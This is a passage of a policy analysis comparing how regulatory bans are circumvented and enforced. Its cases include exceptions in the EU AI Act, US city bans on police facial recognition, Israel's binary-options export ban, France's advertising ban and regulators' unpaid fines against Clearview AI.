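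IG Group accepted about 200 (14%) of the 1,425 retail clients who applied in that quarter. But IG is a listed company with a reputation to protect, and other firms were less careful. In 2022 the FCA described firms that gave customers inducements to upgrade even though the customers did not meet the criteria. In October 2025 it was still warning about high-pressure techniques.

The Court of Appeal's *Linear Investments Limited v Financial Ombudsman Service Limited* (2025) shows how little checking a firm might do. In December 2017 Leslie Willcocks, an emeritus professor at the London School of Economics, applied to put £100,000 into a computer-driven strategy meant for professional investors. He ticked boxes saying he made 40 to 80 CFD trades a year, at the largest size the form offered. Asked to describe his experience in his own words, he mentioned only blue chip stocks. He attached none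 of the evidence the form required. Linear accepted him anyway, and by February 2019 the portfolio had lost about half its value.

The Financial Ombudsman, which settles complaints against British financial firms, concluded that Willcocks had probably never traded CFDs and ordered Linear to compensate him in full. Linear argued that it was entitled to rely on what he had signed. The court rejected this, but told the Ombudsman to reduce the award because of his false answers. A firm therefore has to check what a client claims. The case is less reassuring about supervision, because Willcocks had complained about other things and only an investigator at the Ombudsman noticed that he should never have had professional status. The ruling came almost eight years after he signed the form.

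Britain and the EU are taking different approaches to the numerical criteria. Burness Paull's *Client categorisation*, a law firm's commentary, reports that the FCA found firms treating the criteria as decisive and accepting self-certification. The FCA's *CP25/36* (2025) therefore proposed to drop the numbers, require firms to assess clients better and add a separate wealth test. The EU is keeping its numbers but lowering them. According to CMS's *EU Retail Investment Strategy*, another law firm's summary, 15 significant trades over three years will satisfy the trading criterion, an average of 5 a year instead of 40. The portfolio threshold falls to 250,000 euros, averaged over three years. Linklaters' *EU Retail Investment Strategy* reports that the Council has endorsed the package, and the European Commission's *Call for advice on RIS to ESMA* (2026) assumes publication by January 2027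 at the latest. The EU change will widen the exception to the national bans on binary options without any amendment to the bans.

### Exceptions and exclusions in the AI Act

The AI Act has exceptions within particular prohibitions and also excludes some fields altogether. These exceptions and exclusions differ greatly in how much a user has to prove.

| Exception or exclusion | What the user must show | Who checks before use | Who can check later |
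|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition at work or in education for medical or safety reasons | That the system protects health or life and is necessary for it | Nobody outside the organisation | Market surveillance and data protection authorities |
| Live facial recognition by police | A listed purpose, a specific target, and limits on time and place | A judge or independent authority | The same two authorities, which receive notice of each use |
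| National security, defence and the military | That the system serves only these purposes | Nobody under the Act | National courts and oversight bodies |
| Scientific research | That research is the system's sole purpose | Nobody under the Act | Market surveillance authorities, once someone sells it or puts it to another use |

#### Emotions, health and safety

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) defines the exception for emotion recognition narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, not property, so a shop can't use emotion recognition to catch dishonest staff. The exception also doesn't cover general stress monitoring or software that looks for burnout.

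A chemical plant that wants cameras to detect panic in its control-room operators would have to show that panic there could get people hurt, that nothing less intrusive would work, and that the system monitors only those operators while they are on duty. But the plant makes this assessment itself. An outsider is likely to see it only if a worker complains or an inspector requests it, and in May 2026 the European Commission reported that member states were still designating the authorities that would make such requests.

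Some uses don't need the exception. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* explains that software recognises an emotion if it concludes that a person is happy, but not if it only detects a smile. An employer who wants cheerful cashiers could use software to count their smiles per hour and let a manager decide whether they are happy. That looks like a serious weakness, because cashiers feel the same pressure whether the software or the manager draws the conclusion.

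#### Live facial recognition

The exception for live facial recognition has far more conditions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The country must first have passed a law allowing it. Police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and persuade a judge or an independent authority that the particular use is necessary and proportionate. In an emergency they can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours, but if approval is refused, they must stop and delete the results.

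Police can avoid the ban on live facial recognition by searching recorded footage after the event, which the Act classes as high-risk but does not prohibit. The Act treats searches after a short delay as live, so that police can't escape the ban by waiting a few minutes, but it doesn't say how many minutes is long enough. A Hungarian law has already raised this question. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned events like the Budapest Pride march and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended, an offence punishable by a fine. Article 5 allows live searches for suspects only if the offence carries a possible sentence of at least four years, so the scheme could be lawful under Article 5 only if the searches were not live. Civil liberties groups argued that the searches could happen quickly enough to count as live.

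#### Security, research and private life

The Act excludes a whole system, whoever runs it, if it is used exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes. It doesn't apply to a camera network that an intelligence service runs only to find spies, but it does apply if the network also sends alerts about shoplifters to ordinary police. That second use is hard to prove, because a regulator would need to know where the alerts go and a government can keep that secret.

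Research is easier to police because researchers usually publish their work. A university may build emotion-recognition software and test it on recordings of volunteers. If it then uses the software to check which of its students are bored, research is no longer the sole purpose and the ban applies. The Act also exempts testing before a product goes on sale, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions, so a company cannot avoid the ban by calling its first customers test subjects.

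The deployers' duties also exclude people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional reasons. This matters most for the new ban on intimate deepfakes. Someone who uses an app to undress a neighbour in a photo, for private amusement, may not break the Act. The app's provider still can, so the ban affects home users mainly through the companies that supply them and leaves the rest to criminal law.

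### US city bans on police facial recognition

American cities have tried a stricter approach for longer. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large US city to ban its own departments, including the police, from obtaining, keeping or using facial recognition or any information from it. Oakland, Boston, Austin, Minneapolis and others followed. Portland, Oregon, also banned private businesses from using it in places open to the public.

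These ordinances bind city staff but not the state police, the FBI or the next town, and their drafters knew that face search results might arrive from outside. San Francisco departments may receive such results if they didn't ask for them and they record that they received them. Boston's police may use evidence from a face search as long as no city official requested it. In September 2020 the San Francisco Chronicle reported that a face search had helped to identify a man in a gun case. Police had sent his picture to other agencies in a bulletin, and a regional intelligence centre ran the search. It isn't obvious whether such a bulletin counts as a request.

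The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies for at least five face searches since the ban, none of which produced a match. A San Francisco police spokesman said the requests broke the ordinance and that the department had not authorised them. The department faced no consequences from the city. The Post also reported that Austin officers had received results from at least 13 searches run by police in a neighbouring town, some of which appeared to succeed.

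The count comes from documents, so it misses any request made by phone. New York's police, who had no such ban, used facial recognition in about 22,000 cases between 2016 and 2019. Adjusted for population, that would be roughly 4,800 cases in San Francisco and Austin together, which had 18 known searches over a longer period. Even if the true number of searches were ten times higher, it would be under 4% of 4,800. New York's police may be unusually keen on the technology, but the gap is large enough to suggest that these bans prevented most searches.

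New Orleans is the more worrying example. It banned facial recognition in December 2020, then created an exception in July 2022 as murders rose. Police could send a picture of a suspect in a serious violent crime to a state centre, where analysts ran the search, and the department had to report to the city council. Politico later found that six of 15 completed searches produced a match, and three of those matches were wrong. In May 2025 the Washington Post reported that since early 2023 officers had also been getting live alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras, run by a non-profit, which scanned passers-by for wanted people. The alerts contributed to at least 34 arrests, and the police left them out of their reports to the council. The police chief had paused the alerts in April. The exception's safeguards applied to searches the police requested, but most of the facial recognition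 may have been done by a private operator that sent alerts without being asked.

An ordinance about faces doesn't cover software that tracks people by other features. MIT Technology Review reported in May 2025 on Track, a tool from the company Veritone that finds a person across many videos by body size, hair, clothing and accessories. Veritone had about 400 customers for it, including police departments and universities, and its chief executive described it as an answer to limits on tracking faces. Track is weaker than face recognition because it doesn't supply a name and a suspect can change clothes. But an officer who uses it to follow someone to a shop where they paid by card can get the name there.

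### Do exceptions defeat the ban?

Campaigners against the exceptions to the ban on live facial recognition say that Article 5 gives police a legal route to a technology they might otherwise have hesitated to buy. They argue that a city has to buy the cameras, connect them to a database and train staff before it can look for even one abducted child, and that after that, looking for somebody else costs almost nothing. The New Orleans cameras support this worry, since a system set up to find dangerous people was soon also helping police arrest some people for lesser offences.

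The reason for allowing exceptions is partly political. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban live facial recognition in public places without exceptions, but the member states would not accept this. The alternative to a ban with exceptions may have been no ban at all. The strict ban that New Orleans first adopted lasted only 19 months, which suggests that such bans can also fail altogether.

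Bans without exceptions can also do harm or look silly. San Francisco had to amend its facial recognition ordinance within months because it forbade departments to have the iPhones that city employees carried, which unlock by recognising their owner's face. Without its medical exception, the EU's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces would stop doctors from using it to treat patients there.

Both sides are partly right, and how much an exception allows depends mostly on who decides which cases fit it. I find the objection most convincing where the infrastructure is the main expense, as with cameras. It is weaker for the ban on emotion recognition, because an employer with a real safety problem can install a system in one control room.

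### What keeps an exception narrow

Prior approval works best when the person deciding gains nothing by approving. A CFD firm decides for itself whether a client is professional, and it gains from saying yes, because on IG's figures an average professional brings in about 17 times as much revenue as a retail client. A judge who is asked to authorise a face search earns the same whether or not they approve it. Each approval should also cover only one case. A client who qualifies as professional once can place thousands of bets, whereas police need a new approval for each use of live facial recognition.

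The burden of proof matters because the user has the evidence. Linear lost because it could not show that it had made a proper assessment, and nobody had to prove it meant to cheat. If the Ombudsman had needed evidence of intent, the ticked boxes would probably have been a good defence. For national security uses, the burden in practice falls on outsiders, who have to show that a secret system also serves some other purpose.

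Records that go to someone outside the organisation make the other measures possible. The public knows about San Francisco's five requests because the police had to account for them to the city's legislature. New Orleans also had a reporting duty, but the police treated alerts from a private network as exempt. A better rule would require a record of every result an officer receives, regardless of who ran the search or whether anyone asked for it, and would bar unrecorded results from court.

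## Moving the seller abroad

A seller that can't use any of the exceptions may move abroad and serve the same customers from there. A firm that sold five-minute bets to Germans from Frankfurt, for example, could set up on a small island and keep its German-language website.

Whether the move is lawful depends on which sales the ban covers. The table shows four ways Germany could write a ban and how each would apply to three sales.

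| Sales that the ban covers | Frankfurt firm to a German | Island firm to a German | Frankfurt firm to a Brazilian |
|---|---|---|---|
| By firms in Germany to customers in Germany | Banned | Lawful | Lawful |
| By anyone to customers in Germany | Banned | Banned | Lawful |
| By firms in Germany to anyone | Banned | Lawful | Banned |
| "In or from" Germany | Banned | Banned | Banned |

Under the EU's national bans on binary options, a firm from a country with looser rules must also follow the stricter rules of any country where it has retail clients, as ESMA told the Commission in 2020. A seller therefore can't legally avoid a ban by moving abroad if it keeps selling to retail clients in the country that imposed it, but a firm based abroad may ignore German law, for example.

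### Applying a law and collecting a fine

A parliament can pass a law that covers a company abroad. Lawyers call this power jurisdiction to prescribe. Making the company pay or stop requires jurisdiction to enforce, which a state normally has only on its own territory. German officials can freeze a bank account in Hamburg, but to freeze one abroad they need the government there to act.

Foreign courts often enforce a judgment that orders one company to pay another, but they are less willing to collect a regulator's fine because it is a claim by a foreign state. *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon, cites a 2021 study for the EU's data protection board that found many countries, including the United States, don't treat foreign administrative fines as binding. According to the study, collecting one usually takes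 a treaty.

A bigger fine does not solve the problem, because what matters to the company is roughly

expected cost = chance of collection × size of fine.

If the regulator has a 50% chance of collecting a fine of 20 million euros, the fine costs the company 10 million on average. Raising the fine to 200 million makes no difference if the regulator has no chance of collecting it. The regulator is more likely to collect if the company has a bank account or a licensed sister company in the regulator's country, or if its managers travel there.

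### Offshore companies and the client's own initiative

After ESMA restricted CFDs in 2018, some respondents told it that EU firms were referring clients to providers outside the EU that did not have to follow the limits. Others mentioned firms setting up new departments offshore. ESMA replied that it and the national regulators already knew about these practices.

A firm can easily get around the restriction by referring a client abroad. Suppose a client in Lyon has 1,000 euros and wants more than the 30:1 leverage that a licensed firm may offer on the euro. The firm sends her a link to another company in its group, outside the EU, that offers 100:1. She can now take a position of 100,000 euros instead of 30,000, and a 1% move against her would wipe out her deposit. She may also lose the guarantee that she can't end up in debt.

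A third-country firm, meaning one established outside the EU, may serve clients in the EU only at the client's own exclusive initiative, unless the EU or a member state has authorised it. The rule sensibly lets a German who moves back from Singapore keep using a broker there, and it means the EU does not have to police every resident who looks for a foreign service.

The weakness is that the firm usually holds the evidence of who approached whom. ESMA reported that some third-country firms seemed to be approaching clients in the EU. In January 2021 it warned that some firms were relying on online boxes that clients ticked to agree that every transaction was their own idea. A ticked box is weak evidence here, as it was when Leslie Willcocks used one to claim that he traded CFDs. The EU has since amended MiFID II so that a firm can't rely on the client's initiative if a closely linked company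 solicited the client.

That amendment helps most against groups with a licensed company in the EU, because a regulator can fine that company or withdraw its licence. It helps much less against sellers with no European business. Nobody knows how many clients have gone to such sellers.

Australia's regulator, ASIC, acted in the country where the sellers were licensed. Its 2019 warning led some firms to drop their foreign customers. ASIC did not need to find out whether a Japanese client had contacted a firm first, because the firms wanted to keep their Australian licences and ASIC could take these away.

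### Israel's ban at the source

Israel provides the best test of a ban that covers exports. Its securities regulator prohibited the marketing of binary options to Israelis in March 2016, but firms in Tel Aviv could still sell them to foreigners. On 23 October 2017 the Israeli parliament voted 53 to 0 to end that business too, according to Jewish News' *Israel bans a decade-long binary options scam*. Anyone who stayed in it after a three-month transition risked up to two years in prison.

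The industry was large, but its size is uncertain. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Binary options queen Lee Elbaz jailed for 22 years* (2019) gives estimates of $5 billion to $10 billion a year at its height and describes hundreds of companies operating from Tel Aviv. A US case allows a rough check. The CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, alleged in *Release Number 8231-20* that one scheme with call centres mainly in Israel took in over $165 million in five years, or about $33 million a year. The industry would have needed about 150 businesses of that size to reach $5 billion a year, and about 300 to reach $10 billion. Most of the companies were probably smaller than one that attracted a federal lawsuit, so the lower estimate is easier to believe.

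Much of this was fraud. Salespeople gave false names and locations, and many customers lost most or all of their money in rigged games. One woman in Hong Kong lost about $10 million, some of it borrowed from family and friends.

#### What the law covered

Woliner (2017), a lawyer, explains in *Israel's Binary Options Ban* that the new law forbids "managing a trading platform" for binary options. The term covers making the platform's strategic decisions, running its computer system, setting its prices, clearing its clients' money and operating its call centres. Hiring a contractor to do these things does not avoid the ban.

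Because the law covers the work itself, the owners had to move their staff and offices abroad, not just the company that signed the contracts with customers. If the law had covered only that company, they could have registered it on an island and kept the whole business in Tel Aviv.

Software makers had the hardest time working out what they were still allowed to do. They could develop trading software and sell it as a finished product. But the regulator considered ongoing support to be running the platform, especially if the fee depended on the platform's turnover. The makers objected that most trading software is sold as a service with regular updates, and warned of consequences for the wider technology industry.

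Lobbying narrowed the law. The first draft also covered currency trading and CFDs. Magen (2017) reported in *New Israeli Law Will Ban Marketing of Binary Options Abroad* that the draft would have barred brokers with an Israeli licence from taking currency clients in any country where they had no licence. Israel's regulator would then have backed other countries' rules, much as ASIC did in Australia with its warning. The final law covered only binary options, though the finance minister can add products with parliament's approval.

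A country has little obvious reason to close an industry that employs thousands of its people and harms mostly foreigners. Israel's lawmakers acted largely because of the damage to the country's reputation. Rachel Azaria, who introduced the law, told parliament that Israeli officials kept hearing about the industry from colleagues abroad. Cyprus's regulator also put pressure on binary options brokers, but it encouraged them to bring their call centres to the island, according to Finance Magnates' *24option is Latest Broker to Close Israeli Call Center*.

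#### Where the industry went

Many firms left before the law took effect in January 2018. Giambrone Law's *The rise of the bitcoin* names Cyprus, Georgia and Belgrade as destinations. Finance Magnates' *Unregulated Binary Options Brokers Using Old Tactics From New Places* reports call centres in Serbia, Kosovo, Macedonia and Ukraine that used the same sales tactics.

A Cypriot licence had also let firms sell lawfully across the EU, and The Times of Israel's *Slew of lawsuits filed against Israeli binary options firms* describes Israeli-run companies that did so. ESMA's ban ended this practice for binary options in July 2018. Sellers who wanted European retail clients then had to work without a licence or change products.

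Some sellers switched to other products. Job advertisements for cryptocurrency marketing in Israel began to list binary options experience as an advantage. The Times of Israel's *‘Why so little?’ victim asks, as SEC settles $5m. Israel fraud case* reports that two defendants who settled a US case over a $5 million binary options scheme for $1.2 million went on to run call centres selling CFDs and other investments.

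The most detailed recent evidence comes from a leak of almost two terabytes of data from two groups of call centres in Israel and Europe, including Georgia. According to European Press Prize's *The Scam empire team* (2026), the call centres defrauded at least 32,000 people of more than $275 million from 2021 on, an average of about $8,600 each. Farran and Lozovsky (2025), in *These 81 Investment Platforms Were Part of a Scam Network*, describe dozens of supposedly competing brokers that one operation ran from Israel, Cyprus, Bulgaria and Spain. The brokers offered currencies, gold, oil and cryptocurrencies.

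The law removed a large industry that had operated openly in Tel Aviv, but investment fraud continued there and elsewhere. The surviving call centres aren't evidence that the ban on exports failed, because their business was illegal before 2017 and would be illegal whatever product they sold. But if the law had not been narrowed to exclude currency trading and CFDs, prosecutors could have charged an Israeli call centre for unlicensed sales of those products to foreigners, without having to prove that its salespeople lied.

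Austin Smith, who runs a company that recovers money for victims, called the law "total garbage" because it left fraudsters free to start new schemes without answering for old ones. He was right about the old schemes, as Israeli police had arrested only a handful of people for binary options fraud by October 2017 and prosecutors had indicted none. But the ban did give the regulator a simpler offence to pursue. It later opened a criminal investigation of Israelis suspected of promoting a platform called Pocket Option, according to Finance Magnates' *Israeli Authorities Probe Alleged Binary Options Marketing Involving Pocket Option*.

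No one has published losses from the industry's foreign sales before and after the law, so the share that moved abroad remains unknown.

### Where the AI Act applies

The AI Act resembles the second row of the table, the ban on sales by anyone to customers at home, with some additions. Article 2 binds providers that put AI systems on the EU market or into service there, wherever they are established. It also binds deployers located in the EU, and providers and deployers elsewhere if their system's output "is used in the Union". This description of Article 2 is based on Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text.

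An American company that sells an undressing app to Spaniards is bound as a provider. The output rule also covers systems that never enter the EU if their output is used there. It would apply, for example, if a call-centre company in Manila used software in the Philippines to score its workers' moods from their voices, and a client in Munich used the scores to decide who stays on its account.

Yew and colleagues describe how a company might try to escape the output rule. The Manila company could have a local manager read the scores and send Munich only her own ranking of the workers, then argue that Munich receives a human judgement and no AI output. Or a simple rule-based program in Manila could turn the scores into a grade, so that the last step before the EU involves no AI. The preamble to the Act says that the output rule exists to prevent circumvention, which would help a regulator reject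 both arguments. But the preamble also refers to output "intended" for use in the EU, and a provider might use that word to deny responsibility for what its customers do.

Moving the servers helps less. A German employer that uses AI to read the moods of its staff in Berlin is a deployer located in the EU, even if the computers are in Texas. In a case under an Illinois biometric privacy law, Google argued that its face analysis took place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case and focused on where people had taken and uploaded the photographs, which was in Illinois.

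### Can EU companies export what the EU bans?

In the reverse case, a company in Lyon might sell mood-reading software to a call centre in Manila, which uses it on local workers for local clients and sends nothing back to the EU.

The wording of the Act suggests that this is lawful. The ban on emotion recognition at work covers placing such a system on the market, putting it into service for that purpose, and using it. Placing a system on the market means making it available for the first time "on the Union market", which does not include Manila. Putting a system into service means supplying it to a deployer for first use, or for the supplier's own use, and the words "in the Union" follow "own use". If those words limit both kinds of supply, a sale to Manila falls outside the definition. The company in Lyon does not use the software on anyone itself.

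The Act's history supports this reading. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version that expressly covered providers in the EU that put prohibited systems on the market or into service outside the EU. The final Act omits that provision, and a court would have difficulty reading it back in.

An ambiguity in the second definition is a weak argument for extending the ban as far as exports. The phrase "in the Union" might apply only to "own use", in which case supplying any deployer anywhere would count. But Article 2 separately limits the Act to providers who put systems into service in the Union.

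A better argument concerns what the company does in Lyon. If its own staff run the analysis and send the results to Manila, the company may be using the system under its own authority. That would make it a deployer located in the EU, and Article 2 covers such deployers wherever their victims live. For the same reason, a French group that used the software on its own employees in Morocco would probably break the ban. The exporter's position then depends on whether it is only selling the software or also operating it, a distinction Israeli software makers argued over in 2017. Israel's regulator treated ongoing support as operation. The AI Act has no equivalent rule, so an exporter can host the software and keep updating it as long as the foreign customer decides how to use it.

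The policy case for an export ban is that a banned product does the same harm to a worker in Manila as to a worker in Munich. The EU already forbids the export of equipment whose only practical use is execution or torture. An exporter also keeps its staff and skills in the EU, where it can look for gaps in the domestic ban. Israel was in this position between 2016 and 2017, when firms could not target Israelis but could sell from Tel Aviv to everybody else.

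Opponents can reply that the Philippines should decide what its own employers may buy, and that the buyer would find another supplier within a day because software doesn't need a factory. A milder option is to require an export licence, as the EU already does for some surveillance technology.

The argument that foreign buyers would turn to other suppliers is strong for simple products but weaker for specialised ones, where a few companies may supply most of the market. The argument that other countries should decide for themselves what to allow is less convincing because the EU regards the banned practices as violations of fundamental rights. The EU has left exports out of its ban, although they would be the easiest part to enforce because the company, its managers and its bank accounts are all within the regulator's reach.

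### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, is in the opposite situation, because European law covers it but European regulators can't reach it. It collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells searches of them, mainly to police forces. A customer uploads a picture and gets other pictures of the same person, with links to where they appeared. Clearview says it has gathered more than 60 billion images, many of Europeans.

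The AI Act's ban on face-scraping closely describes Clearview's business but may not apply to it. The company says it has no customers in the EU. If a sheriff in Florida searches for a suspect and uses the result in Florida, nobody has put a system on the EU market or used its output in the EU. The Act also mentions "affected persons" located in the EU. The more natural reading is that this gives those people rights against companies the Act already binds, though Europeans in Clearview's database could argue that it brings the company under the Act.

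The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, reaches further because it applies to a foreign company that monitors the behaviour of people in the EU, even if the company sells nothing there. Regulators relied on it to fine Clearview and order the company to delete Europeans' data.

| Country | Fine | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2022 | €20 million | Officials tried to notify the company through the consulate in New York and got no reply |
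| Greece, July 2022 | €20 million | Nobody from the company came to collect the notice in New York |
| France, October 2022 | €20 million | The regulator added €5.2 million in April 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it had complied |
| Netherlands, September 2024 | €30.5 million | The regulator threatened over €5 million more for non-compliance |
| United Kingdom, May 2022 | £7.5 million | Clearview appealed |

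The fines from the four EU countries total 95.7 million euros. In April 2025 Solomon reported that Clearview had paid none of it. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, wrote that the company was still ignoring the EU authorities and had not challenged their decisions in court.

Clearview says the GDPR doesn't apply to a company with no office or customers in the EU. Its former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, also argued that it could not delete French residents' data because a photograph does not show whether somebody is a French citizen. The difficulty is real, but Clearview created it by collecting pictures without asking whose they were.

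The Greek tax authority could not collect the fine because Clearview has no economic activity in Greece. Greek officials had expected this. They considered a reprimand but chose the highest fine they could to name and shame the company. The fine may have warned other companies, but it had little effect on Clearview.

#### The British case

Of the five countries in the table, Clearview appealed only in Britain, and the case has moved slowly. In October 2023 a tribunal ruled that the Information Commissioner, the British data protection regulator, had no power to fine the company. 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* explains that the tribunal found Clearview's activities to be within the law's territorial reach but outside its subject matter. Clearview's customers were foreign police and government agencies, whose work the law does not cover.

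The Upper Tribunal reversed that result in October 2025. It found that Clearview's processing related to monitoring people in the UK, and that serving foreign governments did not take the company outside the law, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). It sent the case back for a ruling on the fine. In December it allowed Clearview to appeal again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026.

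Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the issues, drawing on the written argument of Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the Commissioner. If Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour, its appeal fails. If only its customers do, the court has to decide whether Clearview's processing "relates to" their monitoring and, if so, whether the company is still exempt because those customers are foreign states.

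Courts are reluctant to judge how another government fights crime, and a supplier such as Clearview can argue that regulating its database means regulating the police who search it. Privacy International answers that immunity belongs to states and that a private contractor can't claim it. That seems the better view, because otherwise any company could put its European data outside British law by selling it to enough foreign police forces.

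Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview denies monitoring behaviour and says an order to delete data could end its business. That suggests it takes the British order more seriously than the EU ones. Even if the Commissioner wins, a tribunal must still decide whether the fine was justified, more than four years after he issued it. He would then have to collect the money from a company in New York, the problem that stopped the Greeks.

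### Which territorial rules worked

The effectiveness of these bans depended on whether a regulator could punish somebody the business relied on. Broad scope alone did not make any of them effective. The GDPR covered Clearview from the start, and the EU's binary options bans covered every offshore seller.

Rules that reach Clearview's customers have worked better than fining the company. Sweden's data protection regulator fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using the service, and the Dutch regulator has warned Dutch organisations to expect heavy fines if they use it. Clearview now says it has no EU customers, and Solomon found that its tool seemed accessible from the EU only through a connection that hides the user's location. Europeans' faces are still in the database, but European police have largely lost a lawful way to search it.

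This method suits products bought by employers and public bodies, which regulators can find and penalize. It does not suit binary options, where the ban protects the customer. It would also do little against someone using an undressing app at home. For these products, regulators can pressure the companies that sellers rely on to reach customers, such as app stores and payment firms.

Criminal law can reach managers even when the authorities can't reach the company's money. Lee Elbaz ran the Israeli binary options company Yukom from Tel Aviv while her staff defrauded Americans. US agents learned that she planned to travel and arrested her when she landed in New York in September 2017. A US court later sentenced her to 22 years in prison. By contrast, in the American civil case that ended in a $1.2 million settlement, the defendants paid less than a quarter of the alleged takings and stayed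 in the investment business.

Such prosecutions appear to influence where fraudsters look for victims. OCCRP's *Trail of Broken Lives Leads to Kyiv Call Center* reports that staff at Milton Group, a Ukrainian operation that worked much like Yukom, were told not to target Americans, Israelis, Ukrainians or Belgians. The journalists thought that US prosecutions might explain why Americans were on the list. The evidence comes from one whistleblower, but it is consistent with sellers choosing countries by the risk of arrest. If so, the prosecutions protected Americans while the operation went on calling people in other countries, including Italy.

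European campaigners want to try the same approach on Clearview. noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria in October 2025, arguing that the company's managers could face prison, particularly if they travel to Europe. The Dutch regulator is looking into whether Clearview's directors are personally liable. Its chairman argues that they are if they knew of the violations and had the power to stop them, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*.

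A ban at the source avoids most of these difficulties, because the home state can close the office without waiting for a manager to travel. Israel shows that this works against a visible industry, and ASIC showed that a regulator can get similar results by warning firms that value their licences. But the method only works if the home state is willing to act. Clearview negotiated a biometric privacy settlement in the United States, where it can't ignore the courts. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that an appeals court threw the deal out in 2026, partly because it offered so little. An American ban on the business itself looks unlikely, since the US immigration enforcement agency is one of Clearview's main customers.

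## Enforcing a ban through intermediaries

An offshore seller can ignore a fine from a French regulator, but it still has to find customers in France and collect their money. It needs intermediaries for both, such as advertising platforms and card networks. Regulators can often act against these companies when they can't reach the seller. Google, Apple and Visa, for example, have offices and bank accounts in countries that ban the product, and they would rather not quarrel with the authorities there over one small client.

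### What a distant seller depends on

A person in Lyon might find an illegal trading site through a social media advert or a search engine. She opens it in her browser or installs its app, registers with her existing Google account, and pays by card to place her bets. A hosting company keeps the site online. Any of these businesses could refuse to serve the seller, though the seller can easily replace some of them.

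| Intermediary | What the seller gets | What the seller can use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising platform | New customers | Other platforms, paid promoters, cold calls |
| Search engine | Customers who are already looking | New pages that rank under other addresses |
| App store | A place on the customer's phone | A website that works on a phone |
| Card network and bank | Money | Cryptocurrency, bank transfers, an account in another company's name |
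| Hosting and network service | A site that stays online | A host in a more tolerant country |
| Log-in service | Quick registration | An email address and a password |

Card payments are probably the hardest service for a banned seller to replace. A bank asks for company documents before it lets a business take cards, and a customer who has to buy cryptocurrency first may well give up. By contrast, losing a third-party log-in button adds about a minute to sign-up for each new customer.

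Regulators can drive a seller out by making its business unprofitable, without closing every route to customers. In The Times of Israel's *Canada passes complete binary options ban, urges Israel to follow suit*, Jason Roy, who chaired the Canadian regulators' task force on binary options, said he hoped to make each Canadian victim so expensive to find that sellers would look elsewhere. Suppose an average customer brings in 1,000 euros and costs 400 in advertising, leaving 600. If advertising bans double the cost of recruiting, the seller still makes 200. If half of all card payments fail instead, it still makes 100. If both happen, it takes in 500, spends 800 and loses 300 on every customer. Two measures that each leave the seller with a profit can therefore cause a loss when combined, which also makes it hard to measure what either one achieved.

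### Advertising bans

France has the best figures, and it is also the country where the law required intermediaries to act. The "Sapin II" law of December 2016 banned electronic advertising to the general public for binary options and for highly leveraged CFDs and currency contracts. *A major investor protection milestone*, published by the AMF, France's financial regulator, explains that the ban binds the whole advertising chain, including media buyers, sellers of advertising space and the sites that show the adverts. According to *Mise en œuvre de la loi Sapin 2 « Interdiction de publicité »* (2016), the trade association AMAFI's comments on the bill, anyone who helped to spread a banned advert would risk a fine of up to 100,000 euros. That fine is a much stronger deterrent to a French news site that sells advertising space than to a broker in Cyprus.

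In 2017 the French authorities warned 140 websites that had shown illegal adverts and reprimanded 30 trading platforms, Castanet and Fliche (2018) told the press in *Rapport annuel 2017*. Nikolova's *France registers drop in complaints about Forex and binaries* adds that most of the platforms were registered in Cyprus and that 161 of the 250 adverts the AMF checked that year were illegal. In 2018 only 51 of 311 adverts for speculative products were illegal, according to FinanceFeeds' *France's AMF adds 53 fraudulent investment websites to blacklist in Q3 2019*. Such adverts, legal or not, had averaged 582 a year between 2014 and 2016.

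The law clearly changed what French people saw online, but its effect on how many lost money is less clear. Complaints to the AMF about currency trading and binary options fell 45%, from 1,035 in 2016 to 566 in 2017. But they had already fallen by more than a third, from 1,656 in 2015, before the ban applied. The AMF's *Trading spéculatif sur internet* (2017) noted that earlier drop, the first since 2011. If complaints had kept falling at the same rate, there would have been about 650 in 2017, so the ban would account for a reduction of roughly 80. The true effect could be larger, since some advertisers may have pulled out early, after the AMF opened its consultation on the rules in August 2016.

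The AMF ombudsman's caseload is a little more encouraging. Cases about unlicensed sellers fell from 43 in 2017 (AMF, 2018) to 11 in 2018, while cases about licensed sellers fell from 55 to 40. ESMA's measures also began in mid-2018, but licensed firms were more likely to obey them, so they don't explain why cases about unlicensed sellers fell faster. The faster fall is consistent with unlicensed sellers having depended on adverts, although the numbers are small.

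The drop in enquiries could also mean that sellers had switched products. *AMF Set to Make ESMA Rules Permanent in Summer* (Kimberley, 2019) reports that French savers sent the AMF 3,768 enquiries about currency and binary options scams in 2016 and 968 in 2018. Over the same period, enquiries about cryptocurrencies rose from 18 to about 2,600, so the combined total fell by only 6%. The ban did not cause the whole shift, because soaring cryptocurrency prices would have attracted fraudsters anyway.

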